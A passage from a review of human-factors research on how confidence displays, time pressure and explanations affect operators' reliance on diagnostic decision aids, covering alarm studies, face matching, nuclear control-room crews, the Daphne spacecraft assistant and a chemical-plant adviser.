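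When participants could not check the containers, they responded to about 70 percent of the ordinary alarms. With the likelihood alarm, they responded to 99 percent of the red alarms and 31 percent of the warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) likewise concluded that people may respond less often when an alarm includes likelihood information, but are more likely to respond to true signals than to false ones. The benefit was clearest under high workload.

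Other participants in the chemical-plant task could click a button to see the true state of a container. The additional alarm level then no longer improved accuracy, as both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but it did save time. People with the ordinary alarm checked 92 percent of the alerts. People with the likelihood alarm checked 92 percent of the warnings but only 37 percent of the red alarms, and they completed more orders. If a control room has a quick and conclusive check, displayed confidence may matter mainly for deciding what to check first. However, a real check usually takes longer than one click and may leave some doubt.

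A further experiment, reported by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether more levels help. 44 students did the same task without the button, using alarms with two, three or four levels (counting silence as one). The table shows how often they responded. The last two columns are estimates, which assume that people who could not check a container were equally likely to respond to true and false alerts of the same color.

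| System | Alerts that participants responded to | Estimated needless repairs | Estimated missed faults among the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 11 | 12 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer again with four. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that missed faults are the more dangerous error. They also suggest that participants with four levels may have reduced them to two, acting on red and amber and treating yellow like green. If so, an ordinary alarm with a higher limit might have worked as well.

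The scoring explains why participants ignored so many warnings. They lost two points for a needless repair and two for a missed fault, so they had little reason to respond to a warning that was right only 29 percent of the time. Responding pays only if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed fault}}{\text{cost of a needless repair}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is about 2.4 at a probability of 29 percent. In a real plant, missing a fault can easily cost more than that.

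The same reasoning applies to a choice between two procedures. If diagnosis A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, B's procedure is the better choice when wrongly following A's would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly following B's. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1, it would have to do more than nine times as much harm. A moderate difference in consequences can therefore outweigh the difference in probability when two diagnoses are almost equally likely. The experiments with vehicles and containers did not test this because they weighted both kinds of error equally.

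### Good advice that people use badly

People may also benefit less from a program's advice than they could because they combine it poorly with their own judgment. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of blue and orange dots, in proportions of about 52 to 48, and asked which color was more common. The forty adults in the first of three experiments worked either alone or with a program that was right 93 percent of the time. In some experiments the program gave only its answer, and in others it also estimated how strong the evidence was.

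The researchers compared people's performance with seven models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgments. In the best model, each judgment counts in proportion to its quality, and if the two are independent, the combined discrimination is

$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{(d'_{\text{person}})^2 + (d'_{\text{program}})^2}$$

In a much less efficient model, the person flips a coin whenever the person and the program disagree. If a person working alone is right 80 percent of the time (an illustrative figure) and the program is right 93 percent of the time, with neither biased toward one color, their combined accuracy would be about 95.5 percent under the best model and 86.5 percent under the coin-flip model. Always accepting the program's answer would give 93 percent.

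Participants' discrimination came closest to the two least efficient of the seven models, and it was similar whether or not the program showed the strength of its evidence. The illustration suggests a reason. A person given only the program's answer could reach at most about 93.9 percent, so showing the strength of the evidence could add less than two percentage points. Combining the program's evidence poorly with one's own can lose several times as many percentage points.

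The format of the confidence information also made little difference to performance. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), the same program gave its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression, or words combined with a spatial display. A likelihood ratio might read 39:1, which corresponds to 97.5 percent when both colors are equally common. Performance remained well below the best possible in every format. The program was nearly always right, so these results do not rule out that format matters when two probabilities are close.

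*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) examined why people rely too little on good advice. Eighty students in Tel Aviv sorted faulty from intact products by looking at bars of different lengths. The researchers set the difficulty so that people would be right about 80 percent of the time without help. Each participant then worked with a program that was right either 90 or 70 percent of the time.

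The results only partly fitted the common explanation that people compare their trust in the program with their confidence in themselves and rely on whichever is greater. Participants trusted the better program about as much as they trusted themselves, although it clearly outperformed them, and they relied on it too little. But their self-confidence had no effect on how much they relied on it. They also used the worse program, which they should have ignored. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people think of the task as teamwork and divide it between themselves and the program without settling who is responsible for what.

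Telling participants after each decision whether they had been right improved their performance and made them trust and rely on the better program more, but it did not stop them from using the worse one. A training simulator could give operators this kind of feedback, although their continued use of the worse program suggests that it would be less effective at teaching operators when to ignore a program than when to rely on one.

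### Numbers that mislead

A display can also fail because it shows a probability that answers the wrong question. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, illustrate this with an airport scanner that detects 95 percent of threats and stays silent for 95 percent of harmless bags. If only 1 percent of bags contain a threat, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

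An officer who reads "95 percent" and takes it as the chance that this bag is dangerous will be far too alarmed.

Du and colleagues tested three kinds of reliability figure on 60 participants, who steered simulated drones and used an imperfect detector to look for threats in photographs. People relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher when they knew how often it was right when it raised an alarm and when it did not, or how often it was right overall. They did worse when they knew only what share of threats set off an alarm and what share of harmless cases did not, because they would have had to combine these rates with the frequency of threats.

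Diagnostic programs can have the same problem. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of simulator runs for each fault gives fault A a score of 0.6 and fault B 0.4, but B occurs three times as often as A in the real plant. Accounting for that difference lowers A's probability to one in three. Even if the scores were calibrated on the simulator runs, the screen would list the less probable fault first.

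The displayed numbers were inaccurate in another way in a newer experiment. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 56 psychology students to avoid collisions while steering a simulated ship, using advice from a program. Half of the students also saw the program's confidence in each recommendation. The displayed confidence was lower on harder problems, where the program made more errors, but it varied much less than the program's accuracy.

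| Problem | Displayed confidence | Advice right | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |

*"Advice followed" combines the students who saw the confidence figures with those who did not.*

The confidence figures brought no measurable benefit. Students who saw them followed 75.3 percent of the recommended turns, against 72.2 percent for students who did not. Those who saw the figures also followed wrong advice more often (60.6 against 51.3 percent), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The figures were too high on the hard problems and too low on the easy ones. A student who saw 67 percent on a hard problem and 77 percent on an easy one could not have guessed that the program was often wrong on the hard problems and never wrong on the easy ones. Pharmer and colleagues did not set out to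 test miscalibration, and no group saw accurate figures, so the experiment cannot show how much the inaccuracy mattered.

An earlier experiment in the same article gave 72 students no confidence figures, but explained beforehand that the program considered the rules of navigation as well as safety and efficiency. The rules favor turning right, and students in a previous study had followed only 48 percent of correct advice to turn left. Students given the explanation followed 61 percent. They also accepted 68 percent of wrong advice, compared with 85 percent in the previous study. The program had also changed between the studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

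### One recommendation or two rival diagnoses

Nearly all of these experiments displayed a confidence level for a single recommendation or alarm. The students who saw "somewhat confident" beside Plan A could work out that Plan B had a 40 percent chance of being right, but the screen did not show that figure. The students chose between two plans and did not have to predict what would happen next, so the task also could not test whether they reasoned from the leading explanation alone.

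Rejecting advice was also simpler than it would be in a plant. Participants who rejected Plan A got Plan B, and those who disagreed with "blue" answered "orange". But an operator who rejects diagnosis A may turn to B, to another of the plant's dozens of procedures, or to no procedure. Hit and correct rejection rates count all of these as the same response, so a high correct rejection rate would not prove that operators had found the right diagnosis.

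*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports an experiment that showed people a program's confidence in each of two rival answers. Forty adults watched a cloud of moving dots and had to avoid it by pressing the left or right arrow key. On some trials they chose the direction, and on others the program chose for them. In half of the trials, the screen showed the program's confidence in each direction on a scale up to 100.

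The researchers mainly wanted to know how much control people felt they had. They measured this indirectly by asking participants to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a sound, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel responsible for the result. Participants felt more in control when they saw the two confidence figures, although a designer might worry that the figures would confuse them. Their sense of control varied with the program's reliability only when the figures were on the screen, and they found the more reliable programs more acceptable. However, the participants judged simple patterns of dots, and feeling more in control does not mean that they chose correctly.

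## Relying on a machine under time pressure

Designers worry about close probabilities mainly because operators may have little time to weigh them. Most experiments on displayed confidence gave everyone the same amount of time, so they cannot show the effect of a shorter deadline. Other researchers have varied the time and measured how much people relied on a program. Their results differ, partly because only some of the programs were much better than the people using them.

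### Matching faces after two, five or ten seconds

Passport officers judge whether two faces belong to the same person, sometimes with help from a face-recognition system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested how time pressure affects reliance on such a system. They recruited 129 adults in the United States online and showed them 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered "same" or "different" on their own, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final answer. Neither answer had a time limit.

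The system was right on 92.3 percent of the pairs, and the researchers told participants so. They created its errors by reversing a real system's answers on six pairs that were hard for it to classify, two for each viewing time. The real system had judged every pair correctly.

| Viewing time | Right without help | Right with help | Answers changed | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
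|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

*The figures for unaided answers follow from the published averages. In the last column, a drop from 50 to 25 percent correct would count as a fall of 50 percent.*

The system's help added 14.8 percentage points at two seconds and 12.2 at ten, a significant difference. Participants also changed their answers more often when they saw the faces only briefly, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the system. But they point out that people with less time made more mistakes, and so disagreed more often with an accurate system. For every 100 wrong first answers, participants made about 48 changes at two seconds and 46 at ten. The shorter viewing time may therefore have given them more mistakes to correct without making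 them much more willing to defer to the system. At every viewing time, they would have done better by accepting all of the system's answers.

When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy from the first to the final answer by 44.4 and 45.3 percent at the two shorter viewing times and by 31.1 percent at the longest. This suggests that time pressure makes misuse worse, as Hua and colleagues had predicted, but the drop did not differ significantly between viewing times (p = 0.29 for the interaction).

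Time pressure may still have such an effect. Each participant saw only two system errors per viewing time, and all 129 together switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 138 times, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The relative figures may also exaggerate the difference, because participants started from a lower accuracy on these pairs when they had less time. A loss of 18 percentage points is a 45 percent fall from a starting accuracy of 40 percent, but only a 33 percent fall from 55 percent. An earlier experiment by the same team, with an easier set of faces, produced a similar pattern, but the effects were not significant.

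Participants switched to the system's wrong answer on 33 percent of the pairs where their first answer was a guess, but on only 7 percent of those where they had been sure. An operator facing two almost equally probable explanations may well be unsure too.

The time limit applied only to viewing the faces, and participants could not look at them again after seeing the system's answer. Plant readings normally stay available, so an operator can check advice against them if there is time. The experiment also used untrained people and a system that gave one answer without a probability.

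### When more reliance helps

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with help from a diagnostic program. Time pressure made them depend on the program more, which improved the combined performance of person and program when the program was highly reliable and reduced it when the program was not. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people in earlier research tended to ignore a highly reliable program when they had enough time, and did worse than the program would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as it would have alone. The 2013 study found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

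Time pressure does not always make people rely more on a machine. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds per image. For half of the images, they had a program that was right 85 percent of the time. Accuracy was 90.4 percent with ten seconds and 83.7 percent with five, but the study found no evidence that people with less time relied more on the program. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments imposed much stronger time pressure. The novices in this study also had little reason to rely on the program, since they were right 88.3 percent of the time without it and 86.3 percent with it.

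The timing of the advice may also matter. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag. Time pressure lowered accuracy for people working without the program and for those who received its advice before inspecting the bag, but not for those who received the advice afterward. A control-room program that displays candidate diagnoses as soon as an alarm sounds follows the less successful order. Asking operators to form their own view first would reverse that order, but it would take time.

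In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject a program's advice about uninhabited vehicles. With the shorter limit, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Seeing more of the program's reasoning improved their decisions but did not make up for the shorter limit.

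Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, gave 93 regional airline pilots a task closer to plant diagnosis. The pilots diagnosed problems in six scenarios by looking up information. Under time pressure, they looked up less and made more wrong diagnoses, and the effect was worse when some of the information conflicted. It made no difference whether the first information came from an automated source. The pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and the more confident ones had looked up less. Of all these experiments, this one is the most relevant to choosing between close explanations, because the evidence for them often conflicts. It suggests that pressure can harm a diagnosis even if people do not rely more on a machine.

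Pilots may also skip the diagnosis. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) reports that 12 airline pilots in a one-hour simulator flight rarely worked out why something had gone wrong, partly because they lacked time and partly because they did not know enough about the system. Many relied on high levels of automation to manage the consequences.

### Why people stop looking

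*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, lists several ways people cope with a deadline. They may work faster, process only the information that seems most important, ignore some information entirely, or lock into one way of solving the problem, even a poor one. In the researchers' own experiment, 16 people matched missiles to missions. When new orders arrived with 90 seconds left, the odds that participants would ask the computer for a plan doubled, but their sequences of actions did not change measurably. Several said afterward that they should have used the computer's plan but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. A deadline can therefore lead people to neglect a machine's help as well as to rely on it more.

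Having a program's help can make people check less. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey) found that people searched simulated medical images less when they had little time, and also when they had a program to help them. They followed the program's advice without checking thoroughly. The better program still removed the harm from time pressure because it was highly reliable.

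*Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a similar narrowing among nuclear plant operators. In 1991, at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, operators on a full-scope simulator diagnosed disturbances with or without DISKET, a program that applied experts' rules. Those with the program made better diagnoses, but their search was "direct and narrowed", while the others searched much more broadly. The experiment did not compare long and short deadlines. A narrow search saves time when the program points to the right fault, but makes it harder to notice when the program is wrong.

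In the luggage task, people can stop searching once they find a gun, but they should search the whole bag before declaring it safe. Time pressure therefore makes people stop early mainly when the bag is safe. With a ten-second limit, correct answers took about 3.4 seconds longer for safe bags than for bags with a weapon, and with a five-second limit the difference was only 1.5 seconds. Similarly, an operator can quickly find a reading that fits explanation A, but has to look much further to establish that nothing contradicts A, or that B fits less well. In medicine, accepting a diagnosis before checking it enough is called premature closure.

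Under time pressure, however, people may rely on a machine's estimate rather than settle on their own first idea. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The experts were more inclined to follow the AI when it agreed with their own mistaken estimate, a form of confirmation bias. Under time pressure they relied on the AI more, but this agreement mattered less, although the researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias. A hurried control-room operator might likewise stick with the program's leading diagnosis rather than their own hunch.

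None of these experiments varied the deadline while showing people two almost equally probable diagnoses, so their implications for such a display have to be inferred. Stopping early would probably do the most harm. When A has a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, many of the readings so far are likely to fit both, so an operator who stops at the first reading that fits A may have learned nothing about which is right. Ignoring less important information would also do harm if operators treat the second line of the display as less important. Working faster would do less harm if operators still make the check that distinguishes A from B.

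Skipping that check in haste does much more harm when the candidates are close. Suppose the check points to the true event 90 percent of the time, whichever event that is. At 0.6 for A against 0.4, an operator who follows the check will be right 90 percent of the time, while one who skips it and chooses A will be right only 60 percent of the time, which means 30 more wrong diagnoses in every 100. At 0.95 against 0.05, the check is not strong enough to overturn A, so skipping it does no harm.

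### Minutes, a crew and written procedures

Control-room operators usually have minutes rather than seconds. This leaves time for checks that a ten-second task rules out, such as sending someone to take a sample. But operators may not know how much time they have unless the screen shows the trip margin time. They work in crews, and their procedures tell them what to check and in what order. They also face other demands. Pan, Yang and colleagues found that complex interruptions made fault diagnosis slower and less accurate on a nuclear simulation platform.

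Experienced people may use the available time better than novices. In *Time-Stressed Decision-Making in the Cockpit*, Freeman, Cohen and Thompson had 41 airline pilots decide whether and when to divert to another airport. The pilots with the most flight experience adapted most to the time available. They diverted early when time was short, and later or not at all when they had plenty. More experienced pilots also made more effort to fill gaps in their information and test their assumptions.

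Licensed nuclear operators can settle on an explanation early. In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) reanalyzed recordings of five crews, each with three to five members, on a simulator at Halden. The crews had no diagnostic program, and the researchers did not vary the time pressure. Each crew handled two emergencies, which lasted between about 70 minutes and almost three hours. The designers had made both too complicated to handle with the procedures alone.

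In one emergency, a small leak began in steam generator 2 after 12 minutes. Another began in steam generator 3 after 20 minutes and grew over the next 20 minutes. The larger leak masked the smaller one because crews could attribute the radiation readings at generator 2 to generator 3. Three of the five crews proceeded as if only one generator was leaking. Two of these sent a field operator to take samples but never followed up on the results. In the third, two crew members repeatedly suggested testing generator 2, but the unit supervisor disagreed and the crew dropped the idea.

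The highest-scoring crew considered several explanations throughout and spoke of a "ruptured steam generator or generators". Another crew learned of the second leak only after a field operator called to report it.

Procedures guided crews through necessary checks, but crews generally stopped testing other explanations once they had entered a procedure. In the other emergency, crews that went beyond the procedures to look for leaks reached the procedures' goals about as quickly as those that did not. The evidence is limited, because there were only five crews and the simulated plant differed from their own, but it suggests that considering a second explanation need not take much time when an event lasts for an hour. In an abnormal event with only a few minutes left before a trip, crews may not have time to do so.

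Some crews first blamed generator 2 for the readings and later generator 3, but still assumed at that point that only one was leaking. A classifier trained only on single faults, with scores that add up to 1, is built on the same assumption. If it had shown generator 3 at 0.6 and generator 2 at 0.4, it might have encouraged the crews to choose between two leaks when they needed to deal with both.

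## An assistant that ranks spacecraft faults by likelihood

A research group at Texas A&M University has come closer than the experiments on time pressure to testing the display that worried the designers. The group built Daphne-AT (Daphne for short), a virtual assistant that suggests causes for spacecraft faults and shows how likely they are. It is meant for long missions, such as a flight to Mars, on which a crew could not wait for mission control to identify an urgent fault. The group measured how well people diagnosed simulated faults when Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain.

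### From readings to candidate causes

Daphne monitors the life-support system, which controls oxygen, carbon dioxide and other components of the cabin air. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the group's home college, the program compares each reading with its normal range and alerts the crew when one falls outside it. The pattern of abnormal readings is the fault's signature. Daphne finds causes that fit a signature by using a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes a graph with several hundred entries and links, which cover components, the anomalies that affect them and the procedures that resolve those anomalies. Daphne can therefore display a procedure along with a cause. Users work with Daphne through a web page that has graphics and accepts questions in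 plain language.

Unlike softmax scores, scores from this kind of matching may not add up to 1. As a simplified illustration, suppose a program scores each cause by the share of its usual symptoms that are present. If a clogged filter usually disturbs five readings, a failed fan usually disturbs five others, and four readings on each list are abnormal, both causes score 80 percent, for a total of 160 percent. Selva and colleagues called the diagnostic algorithms in their first version relatively unsophisticated.

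That version still helped novices. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (2022), Josan, Dutta and colleagues gave 12 people with technical backgrounds, averaging about 25 years old, five faults to resolve with Daphne and five without. With Daphne, they resolved an average of 4.1 faults instead of 2.7 and rated their workload at 46 out of 100 instead of 66. Their awareness of the situation did not change significantly (p = 0.052). Daphne also supplied procedures, so better diagnosis may account for only part of the gain.

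### Explanations from a more or less accurate agent

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, tested whether explaining the agent's advice helps. They divided 30 people into three groups, which used high-, medium- and low-accuracy versions of the agent. Each person diagnosed faults in one session with explanations and one without. The researchers measured performance by the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken, and used surveys to measure the other outcomes, including trust.

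| Measure | With explanations | Effect of the agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Higher | Significant |
| Confidence in own answer | Higher | Significant |
| Trust in the agent | Higher | Not significant |
| Situation awareness | Higher | Not significant |
| Mental workload | No change reported | Significant |

Explanations raised trust, but the agent's accuracy had no detectable effect on it. If this holds generally, an explanation could lead operators to trust an inaccurate agent more than they should. However, the study could detect an effect of explanations much more easily, because each person worked both with and without them, while accuracy levels were compared between groups. If each group had ten people, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between two groups, about 1.3 standard deviations.

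Better performance with explanations may also mean only that people accepted more advice, most of it right. A study of 220 physicians by Prinster and Mahmood (2024) shows how this can happen. The physicians read chest X-rays with advice from an AI system, which came with either a local explanation (about the image at hand) or a global one (about how the system works in general). The trade publication DOTmed reports their accuracy:

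| AI advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

If the advice were right 60 percent of the time and these rates stayed the same, physicians would be right 65.1 percent of the time with local explanations and 61.6 percent with global ones, even though those who saw local explanations were no better at resisting wrong advice. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) likewise found that one style of explanation, arguing from examples, led people to rely too much on an AI system even when it was wrong. Their participants classified handwritten digits and online reviews.

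### Scenarios with an uncertain diagnosis

An inaccurate program can still give every answer with high confidence. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, therefore varied how uncertain Daphne's diagnosis was. Each participant completed one session with Basic explanations, which expressed likelihoods in words, and one with Advanced explanations, which expressed them in numbers and added detailed justifications. Both sessions had a balanced mix of high- and low-uncertainty scenarios.

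Participants performed significantly worse when uncertainty was high, and the researchers report a decline across all their measures, which included trust, reliance on Daphne's advice, satisfaction and confidence. Advanced explanations improved performance most in those scenarios, which is evidence against simplifying the display when a diagnosis is uncertain. But both kinds of explanation included likelihoods, so the experiment did not compare them with a display that names one confirmed cause, like the Chosun program's.

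The abstract leaves unknown how many people took part, how large the effects were and what counted as high uncertainty. It might mean close scores for the leading candidates, but other definitions would select different scenarios. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Two candidates at 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits. One candidate at 0.8 with four others at 0.05 each has an entropy of 1.12 bits. The second case is more uncertain by this measure, although its leading candidate is 16 times as probable as any other. If the high-uncertainty scenarios were mostly of that kind, a designer could learn little from the results about close candidates.

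The decline could also have happened without uncertain diagnoses confusing anyone. If the leading candidate is right 95 percent of the time in one set of scenarios and 60 percent in another, the accuracy of a person who always accepts it will also fall from 95 to 60 percent. Lower trust, reliance and confidence may then be reasonable responses to less accurate advice.

The uncertain scenarios may also have been harder for people working without Daphne, since symptoms that fit two faults are ambiguous either way. Comparing against an unaided group could have tested this, but the abstract doesn't mention one. Suppose people without Daphne got 80 percent of the low-uncertainty scenarios and 50 percent of the uncertain ones right, while people with Daphne got 95 and 70 percent right. Accuracy would fall by 30 points without Daphne and 25 with it, so the difficulty of the faults could explain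 the whole decline.

Advanced explanations helped more under high uncertainty, which could be partly because people had more room to improve. For example, an explanation that doubles the odds of a correct answer would raise accuracy from 60 to 75 percent in an uncertain scenario, but only from 95 to about 97 percent in a clearer one. The 15 extra correct diagnoses in every 100 would still be useful to an operator.

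### Numbers and justifications varied together

The Advanced explanations differed from the Basic ones in two ways at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the numbers helped. A full test would need four conditions:

| | Likelihoods in words | Likelihoods in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **No detailed justification** | Basic | Not tested |
| **Detailed justification** | Not tested | Advanced |

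Let N be the effect of replacing words with numbers, J the effect of adding justifications, and I any further effect of combining them. The experiment measured only

$$\text{Advanced} - \text{Basic} = N + J + I$$

If accuracy rose by 10 percentage points (an invented figure), the displayed percentages might have contributed all of the gain or none of it. They might also have lowered accuracy by 5 points while the justifications raised it by 15. A designer who read the result as support for printing "60%" and "40%" could therefore leave out the justifications, even if they caused the improvement.

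Earlier results suggest that the justifications may have mattered more. In the vehicle experiment, showing more of the program's reasoning helped students tell right advice from wrong, but confidence labels hardly helped. Both labels were verbal, however, so the experiment did not test numerical ones. Prinster and Mahmood treated the AI system's confidence and the type of explanation as separate factors, and a study of close diagnoses could do the same.

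Such a study would also need to test how a justification affects people's choices. It might draw attention to the one reading that fits A but not B, which would help people choose correctly whether the cause is A or B. It might instead make A sound more convincing, even when B is the cause. Reporting both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate would distinguish these two effects.

### Asking for the missing observation

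A justification based on the same readings as the diagnosis adds no new evidence. The first version of Daphne could not accept users' observations, but *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned version that would ask for them. In the paper's example, a signature fits both a clogged filter and a malfunctioning sensor. Daphne would ask the user to look at the filter, combine the answer with the other data and update the diagnosis.

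A visual inspection of the filter is a discriminating check. Suppose the clogged filter has a probability of 0.6 and the faulty sensor 0.4, and the inspection gives the right answer 95 percent of the time in either case. If the filter looks clogged, the probability that it is clogged rises to about 0.97. If it looks clean, that probability falls to about 0.07. The inspection would settle a question that operators might never answer from the original readings, however well the program explained them.

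In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) propose sending a robot when the crew cannot safely make the check. They base their example on a false alarm aboard the International Space Station. On January 14, 2015, an alarm indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into a module. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers on the ground did not see the signs they expected from a real leak, and traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia.

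The researchers set their version of the event on a flight to Mars, where messages to Earth can take up to 22 minutes each way, so the crew has to investigate without immediate help. The program ranks three explanations: a leak, a false indication and another fault in the cooling system. It prompts the crew to report any irritation, haze or unusual noise they noticed before leaving the module. If nobody noticed any, a leak becomes less likely, but the module stays isolated because a leak would be so dangerous. The program then requests a robot inspection near the suspected leak and, when the results change the ranking, shows the crew which observations caused the change.

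The program also records whether an inspection found no ammonia, failed to take a measurement or never took place. These differ greatly as evidence, but a hurried reader could take any of them to mean "no ammonia found". Even a negative measurement shows only that the robot found no ammonia where it looked, so the design requires a separate measurement of the cabin air before the crew returns.

The design separates actions that gather information from those that change the spacecraft's configuration. The crew must approve any configuration change unless it is a safety response authorized in advance. A plant crew with two almost equally likely explanations could use the same distinction, for example by sampling the water in a steam generator before committing to a procedure that would be wrong if the other explanation were true. Lopez-Francos and colleagues ran the full sequence once with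 a real robot and a simulated ammonia reading, but they have not yet measured whether it improves people's diagnoses.

### From volunteers to professional crews

The closest evidence on whether trained operators would benefit comes from missions in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a mock spacecraft habitat in Houston. Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022) describe the first one in an update with the same title as their earlier report. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six scenarios, and then the crew worked together on six more complex ones. They could use Daphne in half of the scenarios in each set.

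Eight crews took part for 45 days each, and their 32 members included engineers, pilots and other professionals. Texas A&M Engineering reports that using Daphne did not significantly change how long they took to resolve faults, although graduate students in the laboratory had worked faster with it. Selva attributes part of the difference to training and experience, since the professionals had more time with Daphne and met more faults. The HERA trial tested the assistant as a whole, so professionals might still benefit from a better explanation of an uncertain diagnosis. But a designer cannot assume that licensed operators will benefit because students did.

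Diagnosing plant faults is much like diagnosing spacecraft faults, so plant operators would probably also want to know which readings support each candidate. The size of any benefit is much harder to predict. The APR-1400 program takes in thousands of parameters, and a justification covering many of them could take longer to read than the trip margin time allows. Neither explanation study's abstract reports comparing shorter and longer deadlines.

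Checks may also be slower in a plant. An astronaut in a small habitat can walk over to a filter, but a control-room operator may have to send someone to another building. At Halden, two crews sent for samples and never followed up on the results, so a display that prompts operators to make a check would also need to show that the result is still outstanding.

A plant crew could share the work, with one operator reading the justification while another watches the alarms, but they would also have to discuss what the program displays. Even talking to Daphne was difficult in HERA, where speech recognition was much less accurate than in the laboratory, probably because of echo. The researchers dropped the plain-language interface for that series of missions.

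## A chemical-plant adviser that recommends an action instead of a diagnosis

Daphne starts from the possible causes of a fault and attaches a procedure to each. A program can also start from the possible actions, estimate the result of each under every explanation, and recommend the one with the best expected result. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built such an adviser for a simulated chemical plant and tested it with 48 volunteers (*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, 2024). It shows the fault it has detected but does not rank the possible faults by probability.

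### From readings to a recommended action

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Two of the three test scenarios concern a methanol tank, where a flow of nitrogen maintains the pressure. The tank can explode if the pressure rises too far, or implode if it falls too far.

The adviser represents this tank in a dynamic influence diagram. The core of the diagram is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to which the researchers added decisions and costs. It has four main parts:

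- **Decisions:** whether nitrogen control is automatic or manual, how much nitrogen and pump power to set, and whether to use the primary or the backup nitrogen supply.
- **Physical values:** pressure, flow and other quantities, each divided into intervals.
- **Consequences:** events such as an explosion or an implosion, whose probabilities depend on the physical values.
- **Costs:** a sum of money for each consequence, about $1 million for an explosion.

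Most of the probabilities come from physics. The pressure, for example, follows from the mass of gas in the tank and the volume it fills. Because the diagram uses intervals, the researchers took 25 values from each interval of mass and volume and calculated the resulting pressures. The share of results that fell in each pressure interval became that interval's probability.

To look ahead, the adviser chains together ten copies of the diagram, each one minute later than the last. The pressure predicted for one minute becomes the starting point for the next, and the adviser assumes that the operator makes the best decision at every later step. It then compares actions by their expected utility:

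$$EU(a_i) = \sum_j U(a_i, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid \epsilon)$$

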